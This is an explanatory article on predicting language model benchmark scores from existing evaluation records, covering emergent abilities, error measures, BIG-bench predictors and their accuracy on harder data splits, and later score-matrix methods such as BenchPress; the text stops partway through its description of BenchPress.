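# Predicting language model capabilities from past evaluation data, and where prediction fails for emergent abilities

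## What is being predicted, and what counts as an emergent ability

Performance prediction for language models means estimating unmeasured test scores from existing ones. A large language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, and developers find out what it can do mostly by testing it. A performance predictor is a statistical model that learns from the thousands of published test results to estimate missing ones. Its accuracy depends heavily on how closely a missing result resembles those it has learned from. Emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones have, have a reputation for being impossible to predict.

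Evaluators want these predictions to save work, while developers and governments want warning of dangerous capabilities. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, point out that an evaluator with a new set of models cannot run every size on every test under every kind of prompt, so the evaluator would like to skip the tests whose results are easy to guess. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic written partly for policymakers, worried that a harmful capability could appear in a large model without any sign of it in smaller ones. An evaluator can accept a typical error of a few points, but someone watching for a dangerous skill cares much more about the one large jump that the predictor might miss.

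### Benchmarks, models and records

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and it can cover one task or many. MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, has multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, including law, history and mathematics. BIG-bench is a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks, such as arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Scores need to be compared with chance level, which is the score that blind guessing would earn. MMLU has four options per question, so chance is 25% and a score of 28% is barely better than guessing. On addition problems where the model must write out the number, chance is close to zero.

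In few-shot prompting, the tester puts a few example questions with their answers before the question the model has to answer. The model gets no further training. The number of examples is part of the test conditions because changing it changes the score, often most when going from no examples to one.

Researchers describe a model's size by its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. OpenAI's GPT-3 family ranges from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the largest model took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, took roughly eight times as many operations. Parameters and compute rise together within a model family, which is a set of models that one developer builds with the same recipe and that differ mainly in size, but not always across families. Wei,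 Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's Gopher but used similar compute.

Each experiment record describes one measured result. Ye and colleagues include the model family, the number of parameters, the task, the number of worked examples and the score, which they rescale to run from 0 to 1. The records below are invented.

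| Family | Parameters | Task | Worked examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 billion | Three-digit addition | 2 | 0.01 |
| Alder | 20 billion | Three-digit addition | 2 | 0.09 |
| Alder | 20 billion | Proverb matching | 2 | 0.38 |
| Birch | 2 billion | Three-digit addition | 2 | 0.02 |
| Birch | 20 billion | Proverb matching | 2 | 0.41 |
| Birch | 20 billion | Three-digit addition | 2 | ? |

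A person could reasonably guess 0.1 for the empty cell, because Birch does about as well as Alder wherever both have a score. A predictor does something similar with far more rows. Other researchers use a simpler layout, the score matrix, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Many of its cells are empty because each developer chooses which benchmarks to run.

### Three measures of error

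Write *y* for a true score, *ŷ* for the predicted one, *ȳ* for the average of the true scores and *n* for their number. The usual measures are then:

- RMSE (root mean square error) = √( Σ(ŷ − y)² / n )
- R² = 1 − Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²
- Median absolute error = the median of |ŷ − y|

Here are five invented predictions, in points out of 100.

| Task | True score | Predicted score | Error | Squared error |
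|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 22 | +2 | 4 |
| B | 30 | 29 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 40 | 43 | +3 | 9 |
| D | 50 | 46 | −4 | 16 |
| E | 90 | 60 | −30 | 900 |

The squared errors add up to 930, so the RMSE is √(930/5), or 13.6 points. The true scores average 46, and their squared distances from that average add up to 2,920, so R² is 1 − 930/2,920, or 0.68. This means the predictions account for about two thirds of the variation. The absolute errors are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 30 points, so their median is 3 points.

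This predictor is excellent by median absolute error but mediocre by RMSE, entirely because of Task E. Excluding that task lowers the RMSE to 2.7 and raises R² to 0.94, but only reduces the median absolute error from 3 to 2.5. The median error can therefore look very good even when the predictor misses every sudden jump, as long as such jumps are rare.

R² also depends on how widely the true scores vary, so the same errors can produce very different values. If tasks A to D had the same errors but true scores of 48, 50, 52 and 50, the RMSE would still be 2.7, but R² would fall to −2.75, which is worse than guessing the average every time. Ye and colleagues warn about this when they compare groups of records, and add that a low RMSE may only mean that a task's scores hardly vary. An RMSE of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 is the same as 5 points out of 100.

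### What can be new in a prediction

Two equally good predictors can have very different accuracy if one was given easier questions. How hard a question is depends on how much of it is new.

| What is new | Example from the invented records | What the predictor may still have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Only the combination | Birch at 20 billion on addition | Birch on proverbs; Alder on addition |
| The family | Birch, with its rows withheld | Alder at the same sizes, on the same tasks |
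| The task | Addition, with its rows withheld | Both families on proverbs |
| The size | A Birch model with 200 billion parameters | The smaller Birch models |
| The release date | Any model that comes out next year | Whatever was public before then |

These labels are imprecise. A researcher who reports a test on a "new family" may have withheld everything about Birch, or only Birch's scores on half the tasks. Withholding only some scores matches the situation of a developer who has run a few tests on a new family and wants to estimate the rest. If everything is withheld, the predictor has little information about Birch beyond its size, and the best it can do is treat Birch like the average of other families. Readers can't compare the two results without knowing which records stayed in the training data.

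Predictions across model sizes and dates can also involve either interpolation or extrapolation. Interpolation stays within the range of the predictor's training data, while extrapolation extends to models that are larger, stronger or later than any in it. Predicting the score of a Birch model with 10 billion parameters would be interpolation even though that size is new, because the records include both smaller and larger models. Predicting the score of one with 200 billion parameters would be extrapolation. A random split, which withholds individual records at random, mostly tests interpolation. It also mixes dates, so a predictor may estimate an old model's score using data from newer models, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

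### What makes an ability emergent

Most later researchers use the definition given by Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As scale increases, the score stays near chance until some threshold and then rises well above chance.

Three-digit addition is the standard example of an emergent ability. According to Ganguli and colleagues, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got it right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion model managed 8%, and the 175-billion model reached 80%. The models' general error in predicting text, called the loss, instead falls smoothly as size, data and compute increase, following a simple curve called a scaling law across several orders of magnitude. Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to climate and performance on a single task to weather. A seasonal average is easier to predict than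 a particular day, and one task is a tiny part of what a model does.

The jumps in these graphs look abrupt partly because the models are far apart in size. Gopher's accuracy on MMLU rose from just above chance to 60%, but the family had no model between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, so a fairly gradual rise across that gap would have looked the same.

Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand to find out how common the pattern was. Two of them had to agree before they labelled a task emergent, because "near chance" is partly a matter of judgement. They labelled 67 tasks emergent. GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA had already scored above chance on 25 of these, and only a PaLM model had on the other 42. On another group of tasks, no model did better than guessing. A task that was in this group in 2022 could become emergent with the next large model, so the label depends on the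 models people had tried as well as on the task.

The threshold for a task can also differ between model families. On 14 of the tasks, PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model scored above chance, while GPT-3 at 175 billion and LaMDA at 137 billion did not, though both had used more training compute. Wei and colleagues suspect that better training data and differences in architecture explain PaLM's results. A threshold learned from one model family may therefore be wrong for another.

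Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, survey alternatives to defining emergence by score curves and favour a stricter definition, which requires a compact mechanism inside the model that explains the new behaviour. Whether such a mechanism exists may be the better scientific question, but prediction studies work with scores, so the older definition suits them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the older definition, along with the objection that the suddenness comes from the choice of metric.

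### Linearity and breakthroughness

Sorting by hand does not scale well, and Srivastava and colleagues, who assembled BIG-bench, had proposed two numbers that describe the shape of a curve. Linearity is high when scores improve steadily with scale. Breakthroughness is high when a model learns the task only past some critical size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate the formulas. Put the models in order of size and take the step in score from each one to the next. Let *I* be the gap between the highest and the lowest score, with a minus sign if the highest comes first. Then:

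- Linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)
- Breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

Berti and colleagues work through an example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90%. The gap between the lowest and highest scores is 85 points, and the steps between successive scores are 5, 10 and 70. Breakthroughness is the gap divided by the square root of the median squared step (√100 = 10), which gives 8.5. Linearity is the gap divided by the square root of the mean squared step (√1,675 ≈ 41), which gives about 2.1. If the scores had risen almost evenly, through 5, 33, 62 and 90%, both measures would have been about 3. They differ in the first case because the one large step raises the mean squared step but not the median.

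This calculation makes breakthroughness very sensitive to the exact scores. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 90% give a value of 89, ten times as high as in the first example, although the final jump is only a quarter larger. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses the same formula but calls it the "emergence score". There is no agreed cut-off for emergence. Berti and colleagues report that they counted only values above 100 as emergent, which would exclude the example above despite its jump from 3% to 90%, but they think values from 20 to 100 might reasonably qualify too.

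### In what sense "unpredictable"?

The 2022 papers tied emergence to surprise. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that performance on a specific task can emerge "quite unpredictably and abruptly", and Wei and colleagues built the point into their account: if small models lack an ability, extrapolating from their scores will not reveal it. Schaeffer and colleagues later separated sharpness from unpredictability, on the way to arguing that both come largely from the metric. Unpredictability needs one more cut, which leaves three claims:

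- The curve is abrupt.
- Nobody can foresee the jump from smaller models.
- Nobody can foresee the jump from any past data.

The evidence from 2022 supports the claim about abruptness, with the reservation about widely spaced models. It also largely supports the claim about smaller models, at least when one looks only at their scores on the task itself. If every small model scores at chance, extrapolating from those scores predicts that larger models will too. Wei and colleagues cite Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without such a change, so the developers had drawn the wrong conclusion from GPT-3's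 flat scores.

But neither paper tested the claim about any past data, and it does not follow from the other two claims. Suppose that Alder's addition scores jump at 50 billion parameters. Someone who has seen those scores can guess fairly well where Birch's will jump, even if Birch's own curve has been flat so far. Scores on a related task that have already risen sharply might also help, and so might a finer measure than right or wrong. Ye and colleagues tested the claim of unpredictability using this kind of record from other models and tasks.

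Wei and colleagues also used "emergent" in a sense that no such test can cover. Nobody has a full list of what language models can do from a prompt, and some abilities may belong to tasks that nobody has thought of setting, which therefore have no column in any score matrix.

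## Predictors trained on BIG-bench records, and how accuracy falls on harder splits

Ye and colleagues chose BIG-bench because its public archive holds unusually many results. They trained predictors on most of the archive and tested them on the rest. When they withheld results at random, the typical error was about 5 points out of 100. The error rose above 8 points when they withheld whole blocks of results, and to 27 points for the largest model in the archive.

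### Earlier predictors

Performance prediction predates the large models. *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) predicted the scores of translation systems and other language software from facts such as the amount of training text and how closely two languages are related. One test compared the predictor with ten translation researchers, who estimated how well a system would translate TED talks into English from various languages. Translation quality was measured in BLEU, which typically runs from 1 to 40. The researchers, who were shown the scores for other languages, had a root-mean-square error of 7.3 points, compared with 6.0 for the predictor and 12.6 for guessing the average every time.

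The predictor did much worse on Portuguese-to-English systems trained on different amounts of text. Its RMSE there was 10.0 points, compared with 1.8 for Turkish to English. Xia and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of high scores in the training records, where only two other results were as good.

In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) trained a predictor to estimate whether a given large language model would get a given question right, but only on one kind of task, tidying up data such as dates and email addresses. If a question was in the test set for one model, it had to be in the test set for every model and every number of worked examples. Otherwise, the training data could have included the failures of Google's BIG-G models on a question, making it easier to predict that GPT-3 would fail it too. Even with this restriction, they found that a user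 could skip about 22% of the questions put to GPT-3 and lose only about 1.5% of its correct answers.

Ye and colleagues predict scores for whole tasks instead of single answers. Their standard split has no such rule, which considerably affects how to interpret their best result.

### The BIG-bench archive

The researchers first cleaned the raw archive. They kept tasks that come as a fixed file of questions and excluded those that need a program to run. They removed two groups of models, T0 and T5, which had only 14 records each. They also removed subtasks with fewer than 100 questions, whose scores would be noisy, and averages over several subtasks. They kept three kinds of score: the share of answers that match the correct text exactly, the multiple-choice grade, and ROUGE-L, which measures how much a model's text overlaps with a reference text.

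They also dropped any subtask on which every model scored zero. That makes sense in a study of existing results, but it excludes the subtasks on which a later model's score could be most surprising.

This left 56,143 experiment records from 51 models.

| Family | Developer | Release | Parameters | Training text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-G, T=0 and T=1 | Google | June 2022 | 2 million to 137 billion | 2.8 trillion |
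| BIG-G Sparse | Google | June 2022 | 51 million to 46 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 8, 62 and 540 billion | 780 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 125 million to 175 billion | 300 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | November 2021 | 44 million to 280 billion | 300 billion |

The records cover 313 subtasks from 134 BIG-bench tasks, with 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 worked examples in the prompt. Testing every model on every subtask under all five conditions would produce 79,815 records, and the archive contains about 70% of them. For most of the missing records, a predictor therefore has plenty of related results to learn from.

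Some of those results are closely related. BIG-G T=0 and BIG-G T=1 are the same Google models run at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. Ye and colleagues count them as two of their six model families. They also treat the 313 subtasks as separate tasks, although some, such as four-digit and five-digit subtraction, have a lot in common. Their cleaned records are public in a code repository called *predicting big bench*, so anyone can repeat the tests with stricter groupings.

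### Seven predictors

The simplest predictor adds up three numbers:

ŷ = μ + b(model) + b(task)

Here μ is the average of all scores, b(model) is how far a model tends to score above or below that average, and b(task) is the corresponding difference for a task with a given number of worked examples. For example, if the overall average is 0.30, an invented 20-billion-parameter model called Birch tends to score 0.05 above it, and scores on three-digit addition tend to be 0.25 below it, then the predicted score is 0.10. The formula assumes that a model that leads another by 5 points on one task leads it by 5 points on every task. It therefore cannot fit a task on which small models score zero and large ones score 80%, unless the same gap appears on every other task.

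A second predictor, adapted from a method for recommending films, adds a term for how well a model and a task suit each other. It gives each model and each task a short list of hidden numbers, multiplies the matching numbers, and adds up the products to get the term, which can raise or lower the estimate. Two other predictors use nearest neighbours. One finds the models whose scores are most similar to the given model's and takes a weighted average of their results on the task. The other finds the most similar tasks and takes a weighted average of the model's results on them.

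These four methods use a grid with a row for each model and a column for each combination of task and number of examples in the prompt. The grid does not show that Birch at 20 billion parameters is larger than Birch at 2 billion, or that a two-example prompt falls between a one-example and a three-example prompt.

The other three predictors use that information. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts the records by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model has more than 50 billion parameters. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. The last predictor is a small neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums.

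The predictors take about 380 numbers as input. Most are 0-or-1 indicators, one for each model family, model, task and kind of score. Six describe the model's size (three ways of counting parameters, and the logarithm of each), and one gives the number of worked examples. No input describes what a task involves, so a predictor can learn about three-digit addition, for example, only from other scores labeled with that task.

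### Accuracy on a random split

For the standard test, the researchers randomly divided the records into ten parts. They trained on eight, used one to choose settings such as the size of the network, and tested on the remaining one. They rotated the parts until every record had been in the test set once.

They also measured how well each predictor orders the results within a task, using Kendall's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if every pair of results is in the right order and 0 if as many pairs are wrong as right.

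| Predictor | RMSE | R² | Rank correlation within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model plus task | 0.122 | 0.707 | 0.36 |
| With hidden factors | 0.099 | 0.808 | 0.34 |
| Similar models | 0.071 | 0.900 | 0.51 |
| Similar tasks | 0.070 | 0.905 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.055 | 0.940 | 0.66 |
| Boosted trees | 0.050 | 0.951 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.050 | 0.951 | 0.61 |

The network's R² of 0.951 is best compared with the first row, where differences in task difficulty and overall model ability alone explain about 71% of the variation. The RMSE shows the gain more clearly. Guessing the overall average every time gives an error of about 22.5 points, the standard deviation of the scores. The simple formula reduces this to 12.2 points, and the network reduces it to 5.0.

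The rank correlations are weaker. A value of 0.61 means that the network orders roughly 80% of the pairs within a task correctly, ignoring ties. Its predictions may therefore be wrong fairly often about which of two models is better at a particular task, even though R² is close to 1. R² is high partly because the network can tell hard tasks from easy ones, which does not help in choosing a model for one task.

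Boosted trees rank results better than the network, although the two have the same RMSE. Ye and colleagues found that the tree methods make more very large errors, which RMSE penalizes heavily and rank correlation does not. They recommend the network for estimating scores and trees for ranking.

They suspect that the grid methods trail because those methods make so little use of model size. *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (2024) later supported that explanation. It also started from a grid method, and adding model size and task descriptions made the method more accurate.

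### Which results were harder

The network predicted results without worked examples less accurately than results with two or three. This seems to be because the first example usually changes a score the most. Scores with zero, one and two examples therefore give a good idea of the score with three, but scores with one or more examples help less in predicting the score with none.

To check this, the researchers retrained the network on one group at a time. The zero-shot results were then not necessarily harder to predict than the others. The gap appeared in the full test because the other groups gained more from the extra training records.

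Larger models were also harder to predict, even when each size group had 1,000 training records, with R² falling steadily from the smallest models to the largest. R² should be compared between groups with caution, but this decline is consistent with the much larger failures on the largest models described below. Emergent tasks were slightly harder to predict than other tasks on this split.

Results from other model families can improve predictions for a family with few records, such as Gopher. A network trained only on the few Gopher records reached an R² of 0.74, compared with 0.87 when it was trained on all six families. The three BIG-G families were the easiest to predict, which the researchers attributed to their similar training. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) gives the predictor information about how models are related. Among models derived from Qwen 2.5-7B, a method that used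 both ancestry and patterns in the scores reached a correlation of 0.72 between predicted and true results, compared with 0.46 for the best method without ancestry.

### How a random split leaks the answer

Suppose that the Birch model with 20 billion parameters has these invented scores on proverb matching.

| Worked examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.24 | 0.39 | withheld | 0.43 | 0.44 |

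The midpoint of 0.39 and 0.43 is 0.41. If the true score is 0.41 or 0.42, this guess is within 0.01 of it, and making it requires no understanding of Birch, proverbs or how size affects scores. The same method would work just as well for an emergent task, because if Birch had jumped from 2% to 80% at this size, the scores with one and three examples would already reflect the jump.

This happens very often in a random split. The training data contains 80% of the records, so if all five results exist, it includes both neighbours of the withheld one about 64% of the time and at least one of them 96% of the time. The random split is a fair test for an evaluator who has skipped a few settings on a model, but it gives very little evidence of how well prediction would work for someone who has never run the model on the task.

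Ye and colleagues point out this weakness, and their first harder split removes it by withholding all of a model's results on a task together, whatever the number of worked examples. In the invented table, this means withholding the whole row. A predictor must then rely on the smaller Birch model's score on proverbs, or on Alder's score of 0.38 at the same size.

The network's RMSE rises from 5.0 to 6.2 points, and the boosted trees' RMSE rises from 5.0 to 6.8. The simple formula's RMSE stays at 12.2 because the formula treats each number of worked examples as a separate column, so it never benefited from the neighbouring results. The leak of those results accounted for only a small part of the better predictors' accuracy.

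### Withholding larger groups

The remaining splits remove more of the surrounding results. The examples again use the invented families.

| Split | Results withheld together | Results still in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A single result | Most results of the same model on the same task |
| Model and task | Birch at 20 billion on addition, with any number of examples | Other sizes of Birch on addition |
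| Family, task and number of examples | Every size of Birch on addition with two examples | The same models on addition with one or three examples |
| Family and task | Every result of Birch on addition | Birch on other tasks; other families on addition |
| Block of families and tasks | Every result of several families on a whole set of tasks | The same families on the remaining tasks; other families on the withheld tasks |

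For the block split, the researchers divided the six families and the tasks into three sets each. They withheld one of the nine resulting blocks at a time.

| Split | Model plus task: RMSE | R² | Boosted trees: RMSE | R² | Neural network: RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.122 | 0.707 | 0.050 | 0.951 | 0.050 | 0.951 |
| Model and task | 0.122 | 0.706 | 0.068 | 0.910 | 0.062 | 0.925 |
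| Family, task and number of examples | 0.132 | 0.658 | 0.062 | 0.923 | 0.056 | 0.939 |
| Family and task | 0.132 | 0.654 | 0.095 | 0.821 | 0.074 | 0.892 |
| Block of families and tasks | 0.138 | 0.623 | 0.107 | 0.771 | 0.084 | 0.860 |

The network predicts slightly better when its training data omits the other model sizes than when it omits the other numbers of examples in the prompt. A result from the same model with one example more or fewer seems to help prediction more than a result from a smaller or larger model in the family.

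Accuracy falls most when the split removes both kinds of neighbour at once, leaving no results for a model family on a task. The trees' RMSE is then almost twice what it was on the random split. The network has a lower error and its results vary less from one test to the next, although the two performed about equally on the random split.

In the block split, the network reaches an R² of 0.860 and the trees 0.771. It would be easy to read this as accuracy on new families and new tasks, but the predictor has records of both. Every withheld family still appears with its scores on the other tasks, and every withheld task with scores from other families:

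| | Task set 1 | Task set 2 | Task set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family set A | withheld | known | known |
| Family set B | known | known | known |
| Family set C | known | known | known |

If the sets are about equal in size, a developer in this position has already run about 209 of the 313 subtasks on the new model family and wants to predict the other 104. This is a realistic way to save work, and an error of 8.4 points may be acceptable for it, but it is very different from predicting the performance of a family that nobody has tested.

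Similar models and subtasks make the block split even easier. For example, the training data may include results for BIG-G T=0 when those for BIG-G T=1 are withheld, or results for four-digit subtraction when those for five-digit subtraction are withheld. Ye and colleagues looked at individual predictions from the family-and-task split and found that the accurate ones tended to have a similar task from the same family, or a similar family on the same task, in the training data. A test that kept all arithmetic tasks or all BIG-G models in the same set would be harder, but they did not run one.

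On the block split, the network ranks models within a task only slightly better than the simple formula, which adds two averages. Its rank correlation within tasks falls to 0.42, compared with 0.37 for the formula, and the values vary so much between blocks that the difference may not mean much. The network still estimates scores far more accurately, but it is little more useful than the formula for predicting whether a developer's new model will beat an old one on an untested task.

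All five splits keep some results for every model family and every task in the training data, which is why the researchers describe their experiments as mostly interpolation. For a task with no training results, the predictor would have only a label it was never trained on, and it would need a description of the task to do better than predicting the average.

### The largest models

Ye and colleagues also tried three kinds of extrapolation. The first withheld all results with three worked examples and trained on those with zero, one and two. Its predictions were accurate, with an RMSE of 6.2 points and an R² of 0.930. The other two withheld results from the largest GPT-3 model and the largest PaLM model, respectively. The archive lists these models at 200 and 535 billion parameters, although their developers give 175 and 540 billion.

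Each experiment had three versions. In the strict version, the predictor used no results from the withheld model. In the second, it still trained only on the other models' results, but the researchers used 10% of the withheld results to choose its settings and decide when to stop training. In the third, that 10% went into the training data.

| Withheld | Strict: RMSE | R² | 10% used to choose settings: RMSE | R² | 10% used in training: RMSE | R² |
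|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three worked examples | 0.062 | 0.930 | 0.059 | 0.937 | 0.055 | 0.945 |
| GPT-3 200B | 0.131 | 0.697 | 0.102 | 0.819 | 0.083 | 0.879 |
| PaLM 535B | 0.271 | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.573 | 0.167 | 0.679 |

For PaLM 535B, the strict predictions have an error of 27 points, which is only slightly better than the error of about 29 points from predicting PaLM's average score for every task.

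GPT-3 200B is a much easier test than it looks. It is the largest GPT-3 model, but the training data still includes two larger models, Gopher at 280 billion parameters and PaLM at 535 billion. The predictor therefore has results for both smaller and larger models, including some released up to two years after GPT-3. Only the PaLM test requires predictions for a model larger than any in the training data. That test also leaves only two smaller PaLM models to train on, the larger of which has about an eighth as many parameters as the withheld model.

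PaLM's performance was hard to extrapolate from smaller models to larger ones. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a forum post from May 2022, compared how much PaLM improved on each task from 8 to 62 billion parameters with how much it improved from 62 to 540 billion. The first gain explained only 4% of the variation in the second. Readers objected that scores on single tasks are noisy, that three models from one family are little evidence, and that percentages understate progress near 0 and 100. The author replied that pure noise should have produced a negative correlation, because a lucky score for the middle model makes the first gain too large and the second too small. One reader thought the PaLM figures did show a positive relation, especially after a transformation that stretches both ends of the scale.

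The post is weaker evidence than it seems, because gains are harder to predict than scores. If PaLM already scores 90% on a task, the next larger model will still score near the top, even if the last few points are unpredictable. The post's method also used only PaLM's own past gains, but a lack of data from other model families can't be the whole explanation for its poor predictions, since Ye and colleagues had tens of thousands of other results and still predicted badly.

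In the second version of the test, the training data contained no PaLM 535B results, but the researchers chose the settings that worked best on a tenth of the PaLM results. That choice alone raised R² from 0.154 to 0.573. Some versions of the predictor were therefore much better than others at extrapolating to a larger model, and the results of smaller models had not shown which ones. The researchers call this overfitting. A predictor can perform very well on all available data and still be the wrong choice for the next model.

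A developer who has finished training a large model can reduce the prediction error by running some tests and adding the scores to the predictor's training data. For PaLM 535B, adding 10% of the results, at most about 157 scores, cuts the error from 27 to 17 points, which is still twice the error in the block split. Before the model exists there are no scores to add, so anyone who wants a warning in advance has to predict without them, as in the strict version.

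### Overestimates and false alarms

Ye and colleagues examined their worst predictions for a model family on a task and found that the predictor had often overestimated the score. In several cases, it predicted that an ability would emerge, but the ability did not.

For example, suppose that the Alder models' scores on a task rise from 2% to 20% as the models get larger, while three Birch models score 1%, 2% and 2%. A predictor trained on Alder's results but not Birch's might predict 2%, 5% and 20% for the Birch models, wrongly extending Alder's rise to them.

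The evidence for a general tendency to overestimate is weak, though, because the researchers selected these cases for their low R². Birch's true scores hardly vary, so its R² is about −500. Tasks on which a family stays near zero are therefore bound to appear among the worst cases. Almost any error on such tasks must be an overestimate, because scores can't fall below zero. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their selection has this effect but still regard overestimation as a common mistake. Testing this would require counting high and low errors across all the predictions, including those for tasks on which the family improved.

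A false alarm leads an evaluator to run some unnecessary tests, but someone who relies on the predictor instead of testing would credit the model with an ability it lacks.

### What the inputs leave out

The predictors' inputs identify a model only by its family, name and size. They omit the amount of training text, even though BIG-G models were trained on more than nine times as much as GPT-3 models of similar size. The researchers would have liked to include training compute and the content of the training text, but developers often don't publish them. They assume that the family label compensates for the missing information, since the effects of PaLM's particular training, for example, should show in PaLM's scores. This works only for families with scores in the archive, and it doesn't help predict how a change in training will affect the next family.

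Six families are also very few for learning how families differ, especially when two of them are the same models at different temperatures. The researchers warn that this makes their results unstable, and that the crowd-sourced tasks may not resemble what people use language models for. The records also predate the spread of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. Both can change scores without changing a model's size, and the researchers would like to study them.

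### Choosing a smaller set of tasks

Ye and colleagues then searched for sets of 4 to 42 tasks that would best predict a new model family's results on all the others. They compared these sets with BIG-bench Hard, a popular selection of difficult tasks, which had 24 subtasks after their filtering. The best of 5,000 random sets of eight did as well as BIG-bench Hard, and so did ordinary random sets of 16. In one comparison, predictions from BIG-bench Hard made a BIG-G model with 2 billion parameters look better than a GPT-3 model, although the GPT-3 model actually did better on 30% of the tasks and worse on only 14%. BIG-bench Hard wasn't designed for this purpose, and its tasks may be too similar in difficulty to represent the rest. Choosing one task from each of several clusters of similar tasks worked at least as well as the random search, which suggests that variety matters a great deal.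 *SimBA* (2025) later tested small sets of benchmarks on models for which the predictor had no other scores, and found that simple regression and nearest neighbours beat small neural networks. The neural network's lead on BIG-bench may therefore depend on having thousands of records and data on each model's size, which many later collections of scores don't offer.

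## Filling in missing scores of recent models

The BIG-bench archive stops at models from 2022. For newer models, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gathers published results into a score matrix and introduces BenchPress, which predicts the missing scores. BenchPress uses only the scores, while the earlier *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (2024) also used model sizes and task descriptions. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, half of BenchPress's predictions were within 4.6 points of the true score.

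### The table

Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with a few prominent models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and read the announcements and technical documents for each. These documents usually compare the new model with competing models, so the researchers added those to their list and read their documents too, until they found no new models. They took some of the missing scores from public leaderboards.

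By May 2026, the score table covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of its cells were filled. Near-duplicates were then merged, and only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8 were kept. The smaller table has 84 models from 13 developers, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of its cells.

The new table merges near-duplicate models, so each model has one row. This avoids a weakness of the BIG-bench tests, where the same Google models appeared twice at different temperatures. Some columns are still closely related. The table includes three versions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, and three years of the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. A hidden score in one of these columns may be easy to guess from the other versions or years.

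### Evidence for two factors

BenchPress assumes that the whole table can be approximated from two hidden numbers per model and two per benchmark, combined as in the BIG-bench predictor with hidden factors. A matrix that can be reproduced exactly this way has rank 2.

The researchers used Soft-Impute, a standard method, to find the best number of factors. It fills the empty cells with guesses, finds the closest approximation to the table with a fixed number of factors, replaces the guesses with values from that approximation, and repeats. The error on hidden scores was lowest with two factors. More factors increased it, presumably because they fitted noise in the visible scores.

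The researchers also tested whether the method was only copying scores from sister models, such as an earlier version of the same product. They removed the newest 17 models and predicted each one separately from the older models and two thirds of its own scores. Two factors still worked best with BenchPress's score transformation, while one, two and three factors did about equally well on the raw scores.

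They also measured how much of the variation among models one or two factors explain in blocks of the table with no empty cells.

| Benchmarks in the block | Models | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These percentages are high partly because the blocks are so small. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so the two largest factors would explain at least 40% of the variation whatever the scores were. With four benchmarks, they would explain at least half. The test on hidden scores is better evidence because a different number of factors could have predicted those scores best.

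The first factor is general ability. All 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction, with GPT-5.5 at the top and small models such as Llama 3.2 1B at the bottom. The second factor separates coding and long-document tasks from competition mathematics and web search. A high value on it doesn't mean a model is strong. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, ranks above GPT-5.5 on it.

Earlier analyses also found a strong general factor but differ on what else is needed to explain the scores. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) explained 85% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks with a single factor, while Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors for 29 models on 27 tasks. In *Benchmark scores = general capability + claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of the research institute Epoch AI found general ability plus a remainder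 that depended on the developer. BenchPress's second factor looks similar, since four of the five models with the highest values on it are Anthropic's Claude models.

### How BenchPress fills a cell

BenchPress first converts each percentage score *s* to its logit, log(*s* / (100 − *s*)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 100, so that a rise from 98 to 99 counts about as much as one from 50 to 67. Differences near those extremes then become easier to describe with sums of products. BenchPress leaves scores that aren't percentages, such as chess-style ratings, unchanged.

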